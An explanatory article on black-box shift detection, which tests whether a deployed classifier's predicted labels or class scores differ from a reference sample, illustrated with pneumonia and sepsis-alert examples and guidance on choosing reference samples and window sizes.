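# Detecting distribution shift by testing a classifier's predicted outputs

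## What the test is for and the ideas it uses

Black-box shift detection is a statistical test of whether a deployed classifier is receiving data unlike the data its developers validated it on. It compares the classifier's recent outputs with earlier ones and needs no true labels for the recent cases. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the method with an imaginary pneumonia classifier. Developers train the classifier in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, of which 0.1% come from patients with pneumonia, and for several months it flags about 0.1% of new patients. In January, it flags 5% of the last week's X-rays.

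Even with no January diagnoses confirmed, the fiftyfold rise in the share of X-rays flagged shows that the X-rays have changed, unless the rise happened by chance. The classifier is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. The rise doesn't show that 5% of the patients have pneumonia, or that the classifier is as accurate as it was in August. An outbreak would explain the rise, but so would a new X-ray machine whose images the classifier misreads, or a new rule about which patients get an X-ray. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is above 5%, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. That is a reasonable guess if the cause is an outbreak, but the flags alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

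Something like this happened in US hospitals in 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). In each of the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, 9% or 10% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after that case, the share was 21%, and the daily number of alerts had risen from 953 to 1,363 even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They suggested that alerts may have become more common because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so the model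 need not have failed.

The obvious alternative, measuring accuracy directly, is usually too slow or too expensive. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* says that for a medical diagnostic, this would require following individual patients for what may be several years, and perhaps ordering tests beyond normal care. Many developers plan no monitoring at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

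### Three kinds of shift

Here x is the input (the X-ray) and y is the true label (pneumonia or not). The distribution of inputs is p(x), the proportion of each class is p(y), the probability of each label given a particular input is p(y|x), and the distribution of inputs within one class is p(x|y).

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, where the same diagnostic logic applies to both groups.

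Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Influenza is the standard example. A larger share of patients have it in winter, but patients with influenza have the same symptoms in January as in July. Medical papers often call label shift "prevalence shift" or "prior probability shift".

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays. Certain patchy, hazy areas in the lung were once labeled "bacterial pneumonia", but after 2020 the correct label for the same image might be "COVID-19 pneumonia".

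Label shift is easy to define wrongly. A slip to watch for is the statement that it preserves p(y|x), which is the definition of covariate shift. Bayes' rule shows why p(y|x) has to move:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Suppose that a certain shadow appears on 60% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 2% of the others, in every season. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.01998), or about 3%. When 5% of patients have it, that probability is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.019), or about 61%. The probability rises about twentyfold even though the appearance of each class hasn't changed. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a cough during an epidemic, and *ELSA* (2023) uses infection rates in people who do and do not take precautions.

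*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes a different error by holding p(x) fixed in its definition of label shift. A classifier's outputs depend only on its inputs, so if p(x) stayed fixed, the distribution of outputs would too, and a monitor that compares outputs could not detect the change.

The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap because p(y|x) changes under both. Guan and colleagues and Dolin and colleagues separate them by requiring that p(x) stay the same in concept shift. Under label shift, p(y|x) changes only because the class proportions change, whereas concept shift changes the relationship between image and diagnosis itself, for example when a medical society rewrites its diagnostic criteria.

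Which assumption fits a given application depends partly on what causes what. Label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses diagnosis as its example, since diseases cause symptoms. Even in diagnosis, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a new scanner or imaging protocol can alter how a disease looks, which changes p(x|y) and violates the assumption. When an unobserved factor affects both the input and the label, Lipton and colleagues note that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly. Several changes can also happen together, and a real January may well bring more patients with pneumonia, a different mix of ages and a new machine in the same week.

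### What the classifier puts out

For each input, a classifier computes class scores, one number between 0 and 1 for each class. They usually come from a softmax function at the end of the network, which makes them add up to 1. The predicted label is normally the class with the highest score, though with two classes developers often choose a threshold instead. An X-ray with scores of 0.7 for "healthy" and 0.3 for "pneumonia" and another with 0.99 and 0.01 both get the predicted label "healthy", so the difference between them is visible in the scores but not in the labels.

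A confusion matrix is the table of how often each true class receives each predicted label. The figures in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers 31,951 hospital stays, are enough to reconstruct one (the lower row is rounded):

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 650 | 399 | 1,049 |
| No sepsis | 3,830 | 27,070 | 30,900 |

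Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 87.6%. The share of stays flagged is a poor estimate of the share with sepsis. In the table, the classifier flagged about 14% of stays, but sepsis occurred in 3.3%, because even a modest error rate among the 30,900 stays without sepsis produces far more alerts than the sepsis cases do.

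Sensitivity and specificity describe the classifier's behaviour within each true class. Label shift doesn't change them, so a change in class proportions changes the distribution of predicted labels as long as the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, invertibility requires only that the classifier flag sick and healthy patients at different rates.

### The two-sample test

Recent outputs will never match earlier ones exactly, so a monitor needs a rule, such as a two-sample test, for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. The reference sample is a set of held-out cases, not used in training, on which the operator records the classifier's normal outputs. The deployment window is a batch of recent unlabelled cases. The null hypothesis is that the outputs on both sets of cases come from the same distribution. The test reduces the difference between the two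 sets of outputs to one number and converts that number into a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large if the null hypothesis is true. The monitor signals a shift when the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

Suppose the pneumonia clinic takes 1,000 independent X-rays a week and the old flag rate is known to be exactly 0.1%. If nothing has changed, the classifier will flag one X-ray a week on average. By chance, it will flag three or more in 8% of weeks and four or more in 1.9% of weeks. A week with four flags therefore has a p-value of 0.019, and a monitor working at the 0.05 level gives an alarm at four flags but not at three.

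The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability that the test signals a shift when there is none. Here it is 1.9%, below the permitted 5%, because flags are counted in whole numbers. Power is the probability that the test signals a shift of a given size. If the flag rate doubles to 0.2%, this monitor gives an alarm in only 14% of weeks. At 0.5% it gives one in 74% of weeks, and at 5%, the rate in the original example, it practically always does. A week without an alarm is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has not doubled. In practice the reference rate is also an estimate from a finite sample, and a proper two-sample test accounts for sampling error in both samples.

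The chance that nothing has changed depends partly on how often shifts happen in the clinic, which the test doesn't measure, so a p-value of 0.019 does not mean that this chance is 1.9%.

### Why the outputs and not the images

The X-rays themselves could be compared, but each contains too many numbers for this to be easy. Even the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers each, and medical images are far larger. Two-sample tests get much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Lipton and colleagues, drawing on earlier theory and experiments, call the increase exponential. A classifier for CIFAR-10 outputs only ten scores, or a single predicted label. Training has also shaped these outputs to separate the classes, unlike an arbitrary summary of the pixels.

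The test also uses outputs that the classifier already computes in ordinary use. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) prefers tests on outputs and on internal features partly because neither requires a new model for each comparison. A domain classifier is a second model that someone must train for each comparison to tell reference cases from deployment cases. Testing outputs is called a "black box" method because it needs no access to the classifier's inner workings, so a hospital can use it to monitor a product bought from a vendor.

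If the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so is the distribution of the classifier's outputs. A genuine difference in the output distribution therefore implies some kind of difference in the input distribution. But the inputs can also shift without changing the output distribution, because many different images produce the same output.

Lipton, Wang and Smola named the method in 2018 and presented it as a test for label shift, together with a way to estimate the new class proportions and correct the classifier. After submitting the paper, they learned of similar estimators in epidemiology work from 1966 on comparing a screening test with a reference test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) then used the method as a general shift detector in *Failing Loudly*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. They tried it on noise, rotated images and other changes that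 break the label-shift assumption, and one of its two forms was the best detector overall.

The two forms use different outputs. The predicted-label test (BBSDh, with h for "hard") applies a chi-square test to how often the classifier predicts each class. The class-score test (BBSDs, with s for "soft") applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the scores for each class and corrects for the number of tests. Both are still used. For example, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulates several clinical sites that share one model and runs a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on each site's class scores.

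### The procedure in five steps

1. Record the reference. Run the classifier on held-out cases and store the predicted labels and the class scores.
2. Collect a window of recent cases from the same version of the classifier. Decide its size beforehand, because the size determines which shifts the test has the power to detect.
3. Test the window against the reference, with the predicted-label test or the class-score test, at a level fixed in advance.
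4. Check for blind spots. If radiologists start giving the same images a different label, the outputs stay exactly as they were, and only new labels or news of the changed criteria will bring it to light.
5. Interpret the result. An alarm is evidence that the inputs have changed. Finding out why, and whether accuracy has suffered, takes other information: admission records, a call to the radiology department, or true labels for a small number of recent cases.

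## Why a change in class proportions shows in the outputs

Without true labels for the deployment window, an operator can count the patients the classifier flags for pneumonia but not those who have it. Lipton and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under label shift, the flags are usually enough to tell whether the proportion with pneumonia has changed. In their three-step argument, p is the distribution behind the reference sample, q is the distribution behind the deployment window, and ŷ is the predicted label.

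### From true classes to predicted labels

Because the classifier is fixed, the share of pneumonia X-rays that it flags depends only on what pneumonia X-rays look like. Label shift leaves that appearance, p(x|y), unchanged. Therefore:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

This is Lemma 1 of the paper. Written out, p(ŷ|y) is the total of p(x|y) over all the inputs x that the classifier labels ŷ, and label shift changes neither the set of inputs nor their probabilities within the class. (The proof in the paper's appendix sums over labels where it should sum over inputs, which is only a slip in the notation.)

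The second step applies the law of total probability:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the true classes y

The share of cases with a given predicted label is the sum, over the true classes, of each class's proportion times the fraction of that class that receives the label. The operator calculates these fractions, p(ŷ|y), by dividing the confusion matrix's counts for each true class by that class's total. In the sepsis example, 62.0% of stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the others triggered an alert, so doubling the proportion with sepsis from 3.3% to 6.6% would raise the alert rate only from 14.0% to 15.7%.

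Many papers write the same equation with a joint confusion matrix, whose entries are shares of all cases rather than of one true class. They multiply this matrix by the ratios q(y)/p(y) instead of q(y). *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses this form to build confidence regions for the ratios.

### When the predicted frequencies have to change

If the class proportions stay the same, the equation gives the same predicted frequencies as before. Conversely, suppose two different sets of class proportions gave the same predicted frequencies. The confusion matrix multiplied by their difference would then be zero. Because the matrix is invertible, the difference would have to be zero, so the two sets could not be different. So under label shift, with an invertible confusion matrix and no new classes, the predicted-label frequencies change if and only if the class proportions change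 (Proposition 4).

The condition about new classes is needed because the confusion matrix has no entries for a class that is missing from the reference population, so the classifier could label members of that class in any way. For example, if a new disease produced X-rays that the classifier flagged at the old overall rate, patients with that disease could replace a random tenth of the clinic's patients without changing the flag rate.

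Proposition 4 lets a test on predictions replace a test on labels. Dolin and colleagues treat detecting label shift as requiring true labels from both before and after deployment. They mention the confusion-matrix method only as a way to estimate and correct for the shift without new labels, and warn that it has its own assumptions. Detection requires less than estimation because the test compares two sets of predictions and never uses the entries of the matrix. The operator relies on the matrix only to conclude that the class proportions have changed when the test raises an alarm, or that they have not when it does not.

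That conclusion also relies on the label-shift assumption, which the predictions alone cannot confirm. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes the same point for a test that has some labels. A deviation from the expected distribution must come from the class proportions if p(x|y) is fixed, but from p(y|x) if p(x) is fixed instead.

### How much of the change gets through

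With two classes, the equation reduces to:

flag rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Prevalence is the proportion of patients who have the disease. The last term is the rate at which the classifier would flag patients if none of them had the disease, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. A change in prevalence therefore changes the flag rate by that change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The table shows how the flag rate changes when prevalence rises from 10% to 15%.

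| Sensitivity and specificity | Multiplier | Flag rate at 10% prevalence | Flag rate at 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.9 | 0.8 | 18% | 22% |
| both 0.7 | 0.4 | 34% | 36% |
| both 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

When prevalence rises by five percentage points, the flag rate rises by four points with the better classifier and by two with the weaker one. The weaker classifier's flag rate is also closer to 50%, where chance variation is largest, so its monitor needs a much larger deployment window to detect the same outbreak.

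Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the multiplier. In the pneumonia clinic in August, a classifier that labeled every X-ray healthy would be 99.9% accurate, but its sensitivity would be 0 and its specificity 1, so the multiplier would be zero. A classifier that is worse than chance can still be used to detect a shift. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.2, the multiplier is −0.6, and the flag rate falls when prevalence rises, which a test for changes in either direction would detect.

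Epidemiologists know the same equation from imperfect diagnostic tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a method from 1978 that solves it for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

We can estimate how far above 5% the real rate of pneumonia in January may have been. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 70%. To flag 0.1% of patients in August, when 0.1% had pneumonia, it must have flagged about 0.03% of those without it. If the only change by January was label shift, a flag rate of 5% implies a prevalence of about 7.1%.

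Estimates like this can be very imprecise. In Edwards and colleagues' example, a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. Correcting for the test's errors gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arises because the validation study estimated specificity from only 32 people without HIV. A monitor that only has to detect a change avoids this problem because it doesn't need estimates of sensitivity or specificity.

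### When changes cancel out

With three or more classes, a classifier can be informative and still have a confusion matrix that is not invertible. Suppose that it recognises disease A well but can't tell B from C:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the true proportions of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the classifier predicts A for 45% of patients and B and C for 27.5% each. If the proportions change to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, these percentages stay the same. Disease C has become four times as common, but no test on the predicted labels could detect the change, however many patients the window contained. The accuracy also stays at 62.5%, but the share of patients predicted to have C who really have it rises from 16% to 65%.

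The same monitor would still detect a change in A. If the operator merges B and C into one class, the problem has two classes and a multiplier of 0.7. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes as one way to handle a degenerate matrix, although the proportions within the merged group can then no longer be recovered.

Lipton and colleagues write that the confusion matrix is invertible in the typical case where the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. This is always true with two or three classes, but it can fail with four. For example, suppose four classes are arranged in a circle, and the classifier labels each one correctly half the time, confuses it with each of its two neighbours a quarter of the time, and never confuses it with the class opposite. Every class meets the condition, but if the class proportions around the circle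 shift from 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, each class still receives 25% of the predictions.

A safer rule is that the matrix is invertible if the classifier labels more than half of every class correctly. This condition also sets a minimum size for the change in the outputs. If the classifier labels at least a fraction a of each class correctly, with a above one half, then the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted frequencies is at least (2a − 1) times the sum of the absolute changes in the class proportions. With a at 0.9, the factor is 0.8, as in the two-class table.

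### Checking the matrix before deployment

Many useful classifiers with dozens of classes won't meet that rule. A more general check is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length. A change in class proportions therefore moves the predicted frequencies by at least this value times the size of the change in proportions, with both changes measured as vector lengths. The value is 0.8 for the two-class classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, 0.4 for the one with both at 0.7, and zero for both of the failures above.

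The check needs only labelled held-out cases. The operator tabulates true against predicted labels, divides by the total for each true class, and computes the singular values of the resulting matrix with a standard numerical routine. The routine also returns the direction of change that the matrix shrinks most. In the three-class example, this is an increase in B with an equal decrease in C, so the operator learns that the predicted-label test would confuse diseases B and C.

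An estimated matrix is almost never exactly singular, because of sampling error. With 100 labelled cases per class, the three-class example would typically give a smallest singular value of about 0.05, even though the true value is zero. A value that small is not evidence that the monitor can separate B from C.

Published values should be read with care because Lipton and colleagues compute theirs from the joint matrix, whose smallest singular value for a perfect classifier equals the proportion of the rarest class. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) notes that with k balanced classes, an ideal classifier has a value of 1/k and an uncertain one has a value close to zero. With pneumonia at 0.1%, even a perfect classifier would score only 0.001. The joint matrix suits estimation of the ratios q(y)/p(y), because the estimates become unstable when that matrix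 is nearly singular. For judging a detector, dividing by the class totals first is clearer because a perfect classifier then always scores 1.

### Why class scores can separate what labels cannot

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends Lemma 1 from predicted labels to anything computed from the input, including the full set of class scores. Under label shift, the distribution of these scores within each true class also stays the same. Linear independence replaces invertibility as the condition, meaning that no class's score distribution is a weighted combination of the other classes' distributions, even if weights can be negative.

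Diseases B and C can meet this condition even when their predicted labels match. Suppose that, among patients labeled B, those with B usually get a B score near 0.8 and those with C usually get one near 0.5. If C replaces B in the population, the predicted labels stay the same, but more of the B scores will be near 0.5, which the class-score test can detect. If the classifier has learned nothing that distinguishes the two diseases, their scores will have the same distribution and the class-score test will miss the change too.

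Scores also help with rare classes. When a disease is rare and the image only partly reveals it, the classifier may never score it highest and so never predict it. During an outbreak, the classifier could still label every image "healthy" while its scores for the disease rose from 0.05 to 0.3. Lipton and colleagues recommend using the scores in such cases.

The check before deployment also works with scores. The operator replaces each entry of the confusion matrix with the average score that members of that entry's true class receive for its predicted class. Garg and colleagues call the result the soft confusion matrix and prove that, for a calibrated classifier, it is invertible exactly when the score distributions satisfy a slightly stricter form of linear independence. A classifier is calibrated when its scores equal true frequencies, so that 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 for a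 class belong to it. However, the class-score test examines each score separately, so it can miss a difference that appears only in how the scores occur together.

Garg and colleagues also measured how much information the predicted labels lose. On simulated data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, they compared the confusion-matrix estimate of the new class proportions with a maximum-likelihood estimate based on calibrated scores. The likelihood estimate's mean squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. When they gave the likelihood method only the information in the confusion matrix, the advantage disappeared. These results are a good reason to expect that a test on scores has more power than a test on predicted labels, although the experiments measured only estimation error.

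### What a poor classifier does to the test

The false-alarm rate does not depend on how good the classifier is. If the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so is the distribution of outputs, even if the classifier's weights are random. A two-sample test therefore keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level, provided that the cases are independent and the reference cases were not used in training. A poor classifier reduces the test's power, because its outputs change less when the inputs shift.

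Tests on other learned representations behave in the same way. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (2019) compares samples using the internal features of a neural network. It describes a setting in which its test is no longer guaranteed to eventually detect every difference, although the test still controls the false-alarm rate in large samples. Mediocre features reduced the power of competing methods more than the power of the paper's own test.

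Poor calibration does not invalidate the test either. An overconfident classifier might give a score of 0.99 where 0.8 would be right, but it does so in both samples, and the test never treats the score as a probability. In a two-class problem, an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic if the operator applies it to both samples. Calibration matters much more for the maximum-likelihood estimate. In a simple two-class example, Garg and colleagues show that the estimate's error grows in proportion to the miscalibration and remains however much data is used.

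### Without the label-shift assumption

An operator rarely knows that a shift is pure label shift, so Lipton and colleagues add a weaker result, Proposition 5, which covers any fixed classifier and any kind of shift. Under this result, a difference in the output distribution proves that the inputs have changed, even if the classifier is useless and its confusion matrix is singular. It doesn't prove that the class proportions have changed, because that conclusion requires Proposition 4.

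Outside label shift, equal predicted-label frequencies are very little proof that the distribution is unchanged. Each label goes to the same share of images as before, but those images may be completely different. Rabanser and colleagues say such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone is trying to deceive the system. They justify the method by its results and don't claim that it protects against a deliberate attack. Their introduction also summarises the 2018 result as if an invertible confusion matrix were enough to reduce detecting any shift to comparing outputs. That is true only under label shift, an assumption they mention a few sentences later.

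Sometimes the outputs alone can rule out label shift. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the flag rate must be between 10%, when nobody is sick, and 90%, when everybody is. A flag rate of 7% would imply a prevalence of about −4%. Edwards and colleagues note that an impossible estimate can mean that the sensitivity and specificity from the validation study do not apply to the new population. If the window is large enough to rule out chance, something other than the class proportions has changed.

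Lipton and colleagues propose a more general check for operators who can access the inputs. The operator estimates the new class proportions, reweights the labelled reference cases to match them, and uses a kernel method to measure the distance between the reweighted inputs and the inputs in the deployment window. If label shift describes the change well, the remaining distance should be no larger than sampling error would produce.

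### The first experiment

Lipton and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They randomly split its training images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each. To create label shift, they removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets but not from the test set. If fives make up a tenth of the images, removing half of them lowers their share to 5.3%. The classifier was a small neural network with 256 hidden units, trained for five passes through the data. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its outputs on the validation and test sets.

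They compared this test with a kernel test that worked directly on the images and with an "oracle" that compared the true labels on both sides. A real operator couldn't run the oracle, but it showed how well a test could perform with a perfect classifier.

With no fives removed, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be when the false-alarm rate is correct at every level. With about half the fives removed (50% in the text, 60% in the figure's caption), the test on outputs had more power than the kernel test on images and came close to the oracle. With 80% removed, a network trained for one pass gave a much less powerful test than the same network after five passes. The one-pass network's confusion matrix also had a lower smallest singular value, as the theory predicts.

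The experiment is good evidence that the argument works with finite samples, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers produced the shift by removing images of one class, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption was true, and handwritten digits are easy to classify. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was also a slightly awkward choice, because the paper treats the classifier's output as a single number. If that number is the predicted digit, the result depends on the numerical order of the digits, which is irrelevant to whether their proportions have changed. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by using a chi-square test for predicted labels, which ignores their order.

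## Choosing the reference sample and the deployment window

A two-sample test responds to any difference between two sets of outputs, whatever the cause. If the operator collects or processes the reference sample differently from the deployment window, the monitor will raise alarms unrelated to the patients. The first task is to remove such differences, and the second is to make both samples large enough.

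### Held-out cases and identical software

A neural network is usually more confident on its training cases than on new ones. Suppose a classifier gives a pneumonia score below 0.01 to 95% of its training X-rays, but to only 80% of new X-rays from the same clinic. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two samples in the share of scores below any given value, which here is at least 15 percentage points. With 5,000 training X-rays as the reference and a window of 500 new ones, a gap of about 7 points triggers an alarm, so the monitor would raise one for almost every window even though nothing about the patients had changed.

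Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models on one part of the data and running every test on two other parts. If any of a patient's images were in the training set, that patient's other images should also stay out of the reference. The network never learned directly from the validation cases, but developers often use them to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, which favours a version that happens to do well on them. A separate sample is therefore safer if there are enough cases.

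Both sets of outputs must come from the same version of the classifier, so after an update the operator has to run the reference cases through the new version. The images also need the same preparation. For example, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, cropped photographs of the retina to a square and resized them to 512 × 512 pixels. They also kept only the 91% of images that human graders had judged good enough to interpret. If a clinic used a reference like this but monitored every image its cameras produced, images like the rejected 9% would appear only in the deployment window.

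Rounding alone can cause an alarm. Suppose a database stores the reference scores to two decimal places, while the monitor receives recent scores at full precision. If 90% of X-rays have a pneumonia score between 0 and 0.005, all of these become exactly 0 in the database. The share of scores at or below zero is then 90% in the reference and 0% in the window, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is at least 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. To check for this kind of problem, one can send some reference images through the live system and compare each new score with the stored one. Because the images are identical, any difference larger than numerical noise comes from the software.

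### Which period to use as the reference

The validation set is the natural first choice for the reference sample, because the developer's accuracy figures come from it. Koch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of medical software test periodically for shifts from their clinical validation data. In their study, the classifier's sensitivity to diabetic eye disease that needs a referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. A clinic whose patients come mainly from one group would therefore want to know that its patients differ from the validation sample.

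A single hospital will often differ permanently from a validation set that came from many hospitals. Once the operator has investigated that difference, an alarm that repeats every week because of it is useless for detecting anything new. The operator can then switch to a reference sample from the first weeks at the site. The monitor may not detect a fault that was already present in those weeks, so it's worth comparing them with the validation set and checking some true labels before switching.

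Seasonal diseases are a reason to take the reference sample from the same season of the previous year. A monitor that compares January with July will flag the winter rise in influenza every year. Comparing January with the previous January removes the expected part of the change. If the classifier has changed since then, the operator can run the current version on last year's archived images. However, this comparison relies on one earlier winter, which may have been unusual.

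All of these references can stay fixed, whereas a rolling reference moves forward in time. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a rolling reference to study chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system during the first wave of COVID-19. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them so that the same patients would not appear in both samples. Their detector, which combined the classifier's outputs with image features, signalled the start of the wave and also its end, though with a delay. The second signal makes sense because the rolling reference by then contained images from the wave. With a fixed reference from before the pandemic, the alarms should have continued during the wave and stopped when the usual patients returned.

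Rolling references are bad at detecting slow drift because they drift along with the data. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of patients at first and half a percentage point more each month, and each sample contains 1,000 independent cases. After a year the flag rate is 16%. A test against the original reference would detect this change about 98% of the time. With a reference from two months earlier, the test compares 15% with 16% and would give an alarm only about 10% of the time. A monitor that has to catch slow drift therefore needs a fixed reference. An operator can run a rolling one alongside it to help date sudden changes, although more tests mean more false alarms.

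### The size of the reference

With n cases in the reference, m in the window and a true flag rate of r in both, the variance of the difference between the two observed flag rates is:

r(1 − r)(1/n + 1/m) = r(1 − r) / [nm/(n + m)]

The precision of the comparison therefore depends on the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), as it does in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a window of 500, a reference of 500 gives an effective size of 250, a reference of 5,000 gives 455, and an unlimited reference gives 500. The 2,000 reference images that *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* used for chest X-rays would give 400. A reference ten times as large as the window provides 91% of the maximum effective size, so beyond that point only a larger window helps much.

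A large reference also protects against bad luck in sampling. The operator draws the reference once and uses it in every test, so if its flag rate is too low by chance, the error affects every later comparison. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the references the operator might have drawn. If the true flag rate is 10%, a reference of 500 cases could come out two standard errors too low, at 7.3%. About a quarter of windows of 500 would then give a false alarm. With a reference of 5,000, a flag rate two standard errors too low would be 9.2%, and about 9% of windows would give a false alarm.

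### The length of the window

A larger window detects smaller shifts but takes longer to fill. The table shows this trade-off for a clinic that takes 1,000 X-rays a week, has a reference sample of 5,000 and normally flags 10% of patients. The last column gives the rise in the flag rate that a test at the 0.05 level would detect 80% of the time.

| Window | Time to fill | Effective size | Detectable rise |
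|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | under two days | 238 | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | one week | 833 | 3.0 points |
| 4,000 | four weeks | 2,222 | 1.9 points |

A larger window can make a brief shift harder to detect. If the flag rate rises by four points for one week, a weekly window will detect the rise about 95% of the time. In a four-week window, the same rise averages out to one point, and the test will detect it only about a third of the time. Windows shorter than a week are a problem in hospitals where weekend patients are mostly emergencies, because a weekend window would differ from the reference every time.

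Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied how window size affects shift detection for classifiers of aerial photographs, which might run on a drone during a search and rescue. They trained networks on one collection of photographs and then presented images from two others in windows of 16, 32 and 64. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. Larger windows generally improved detection, though how much depended on the method. With that network and collection, a Cramér–von Mises test (a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, while a detector based on Hellinger distance did poorly with small windows.

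These detectors compared the network's internal features, so the results don't show how many cases a test on outputs would need. The detection rates also cover only windows that contained a shift, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The methods are therefore hard to rank without their false-alarm rates.

Almansour and Tonguz divide the detection delay into the time needed to collect a window and the time needed to compute the result. They measured only the second, because the first depends on how fast images arrive. Computing time can matter on a drone that must react within milliseconds, but in a clinic almost all of the delay comes from waiting for patients. Kore and colleagues point out that 4,000 chest X-rays may take a large provider days to collect and a small one months. When patient numbers fell early in the pandemic, they extended their 30-day periods until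 each contained 500 images, which made the delay longer just when the patients were changing.

No window size suits every shift. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the class-score test needed 20 images to detect more than half of the large shifts, 500 for medium shifts and 10,000 for small ones. With only 100 images, Koch and colleagues' version of the same test always detected a change to patients who all had other eye diseases. When Kore and colleagues replaced part of their sample with X-rays of men, their combined detector's p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the sample. The operator should decide the smallest change that would matter in the clinic and choose a window large enough to detect it.

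### Several images from one patient

All of these calculations assume independent cases. Medical images often come in groups, and two images from the same exam usually get similar scores. If each exam has k images and the correlation between the outputs for two images from the same exam is ρ, the variance of an average over all the images is larger than it would be for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

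design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With four images per exam and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so a sample of 1,000 images provides as much information as 1,000 / 2.5 = 400 independent ones. Adding more images per exam helps very little, because at this correlation an exam never provides more information than two independent images, however many it contains.

A standard test that treats all 1,000 images as independent will underestimate how much the outputs vary by chance. If both samples have a design effect of 2.5, a test of the flag rate at the 0.05 level gives false alarms about 21% of the time.

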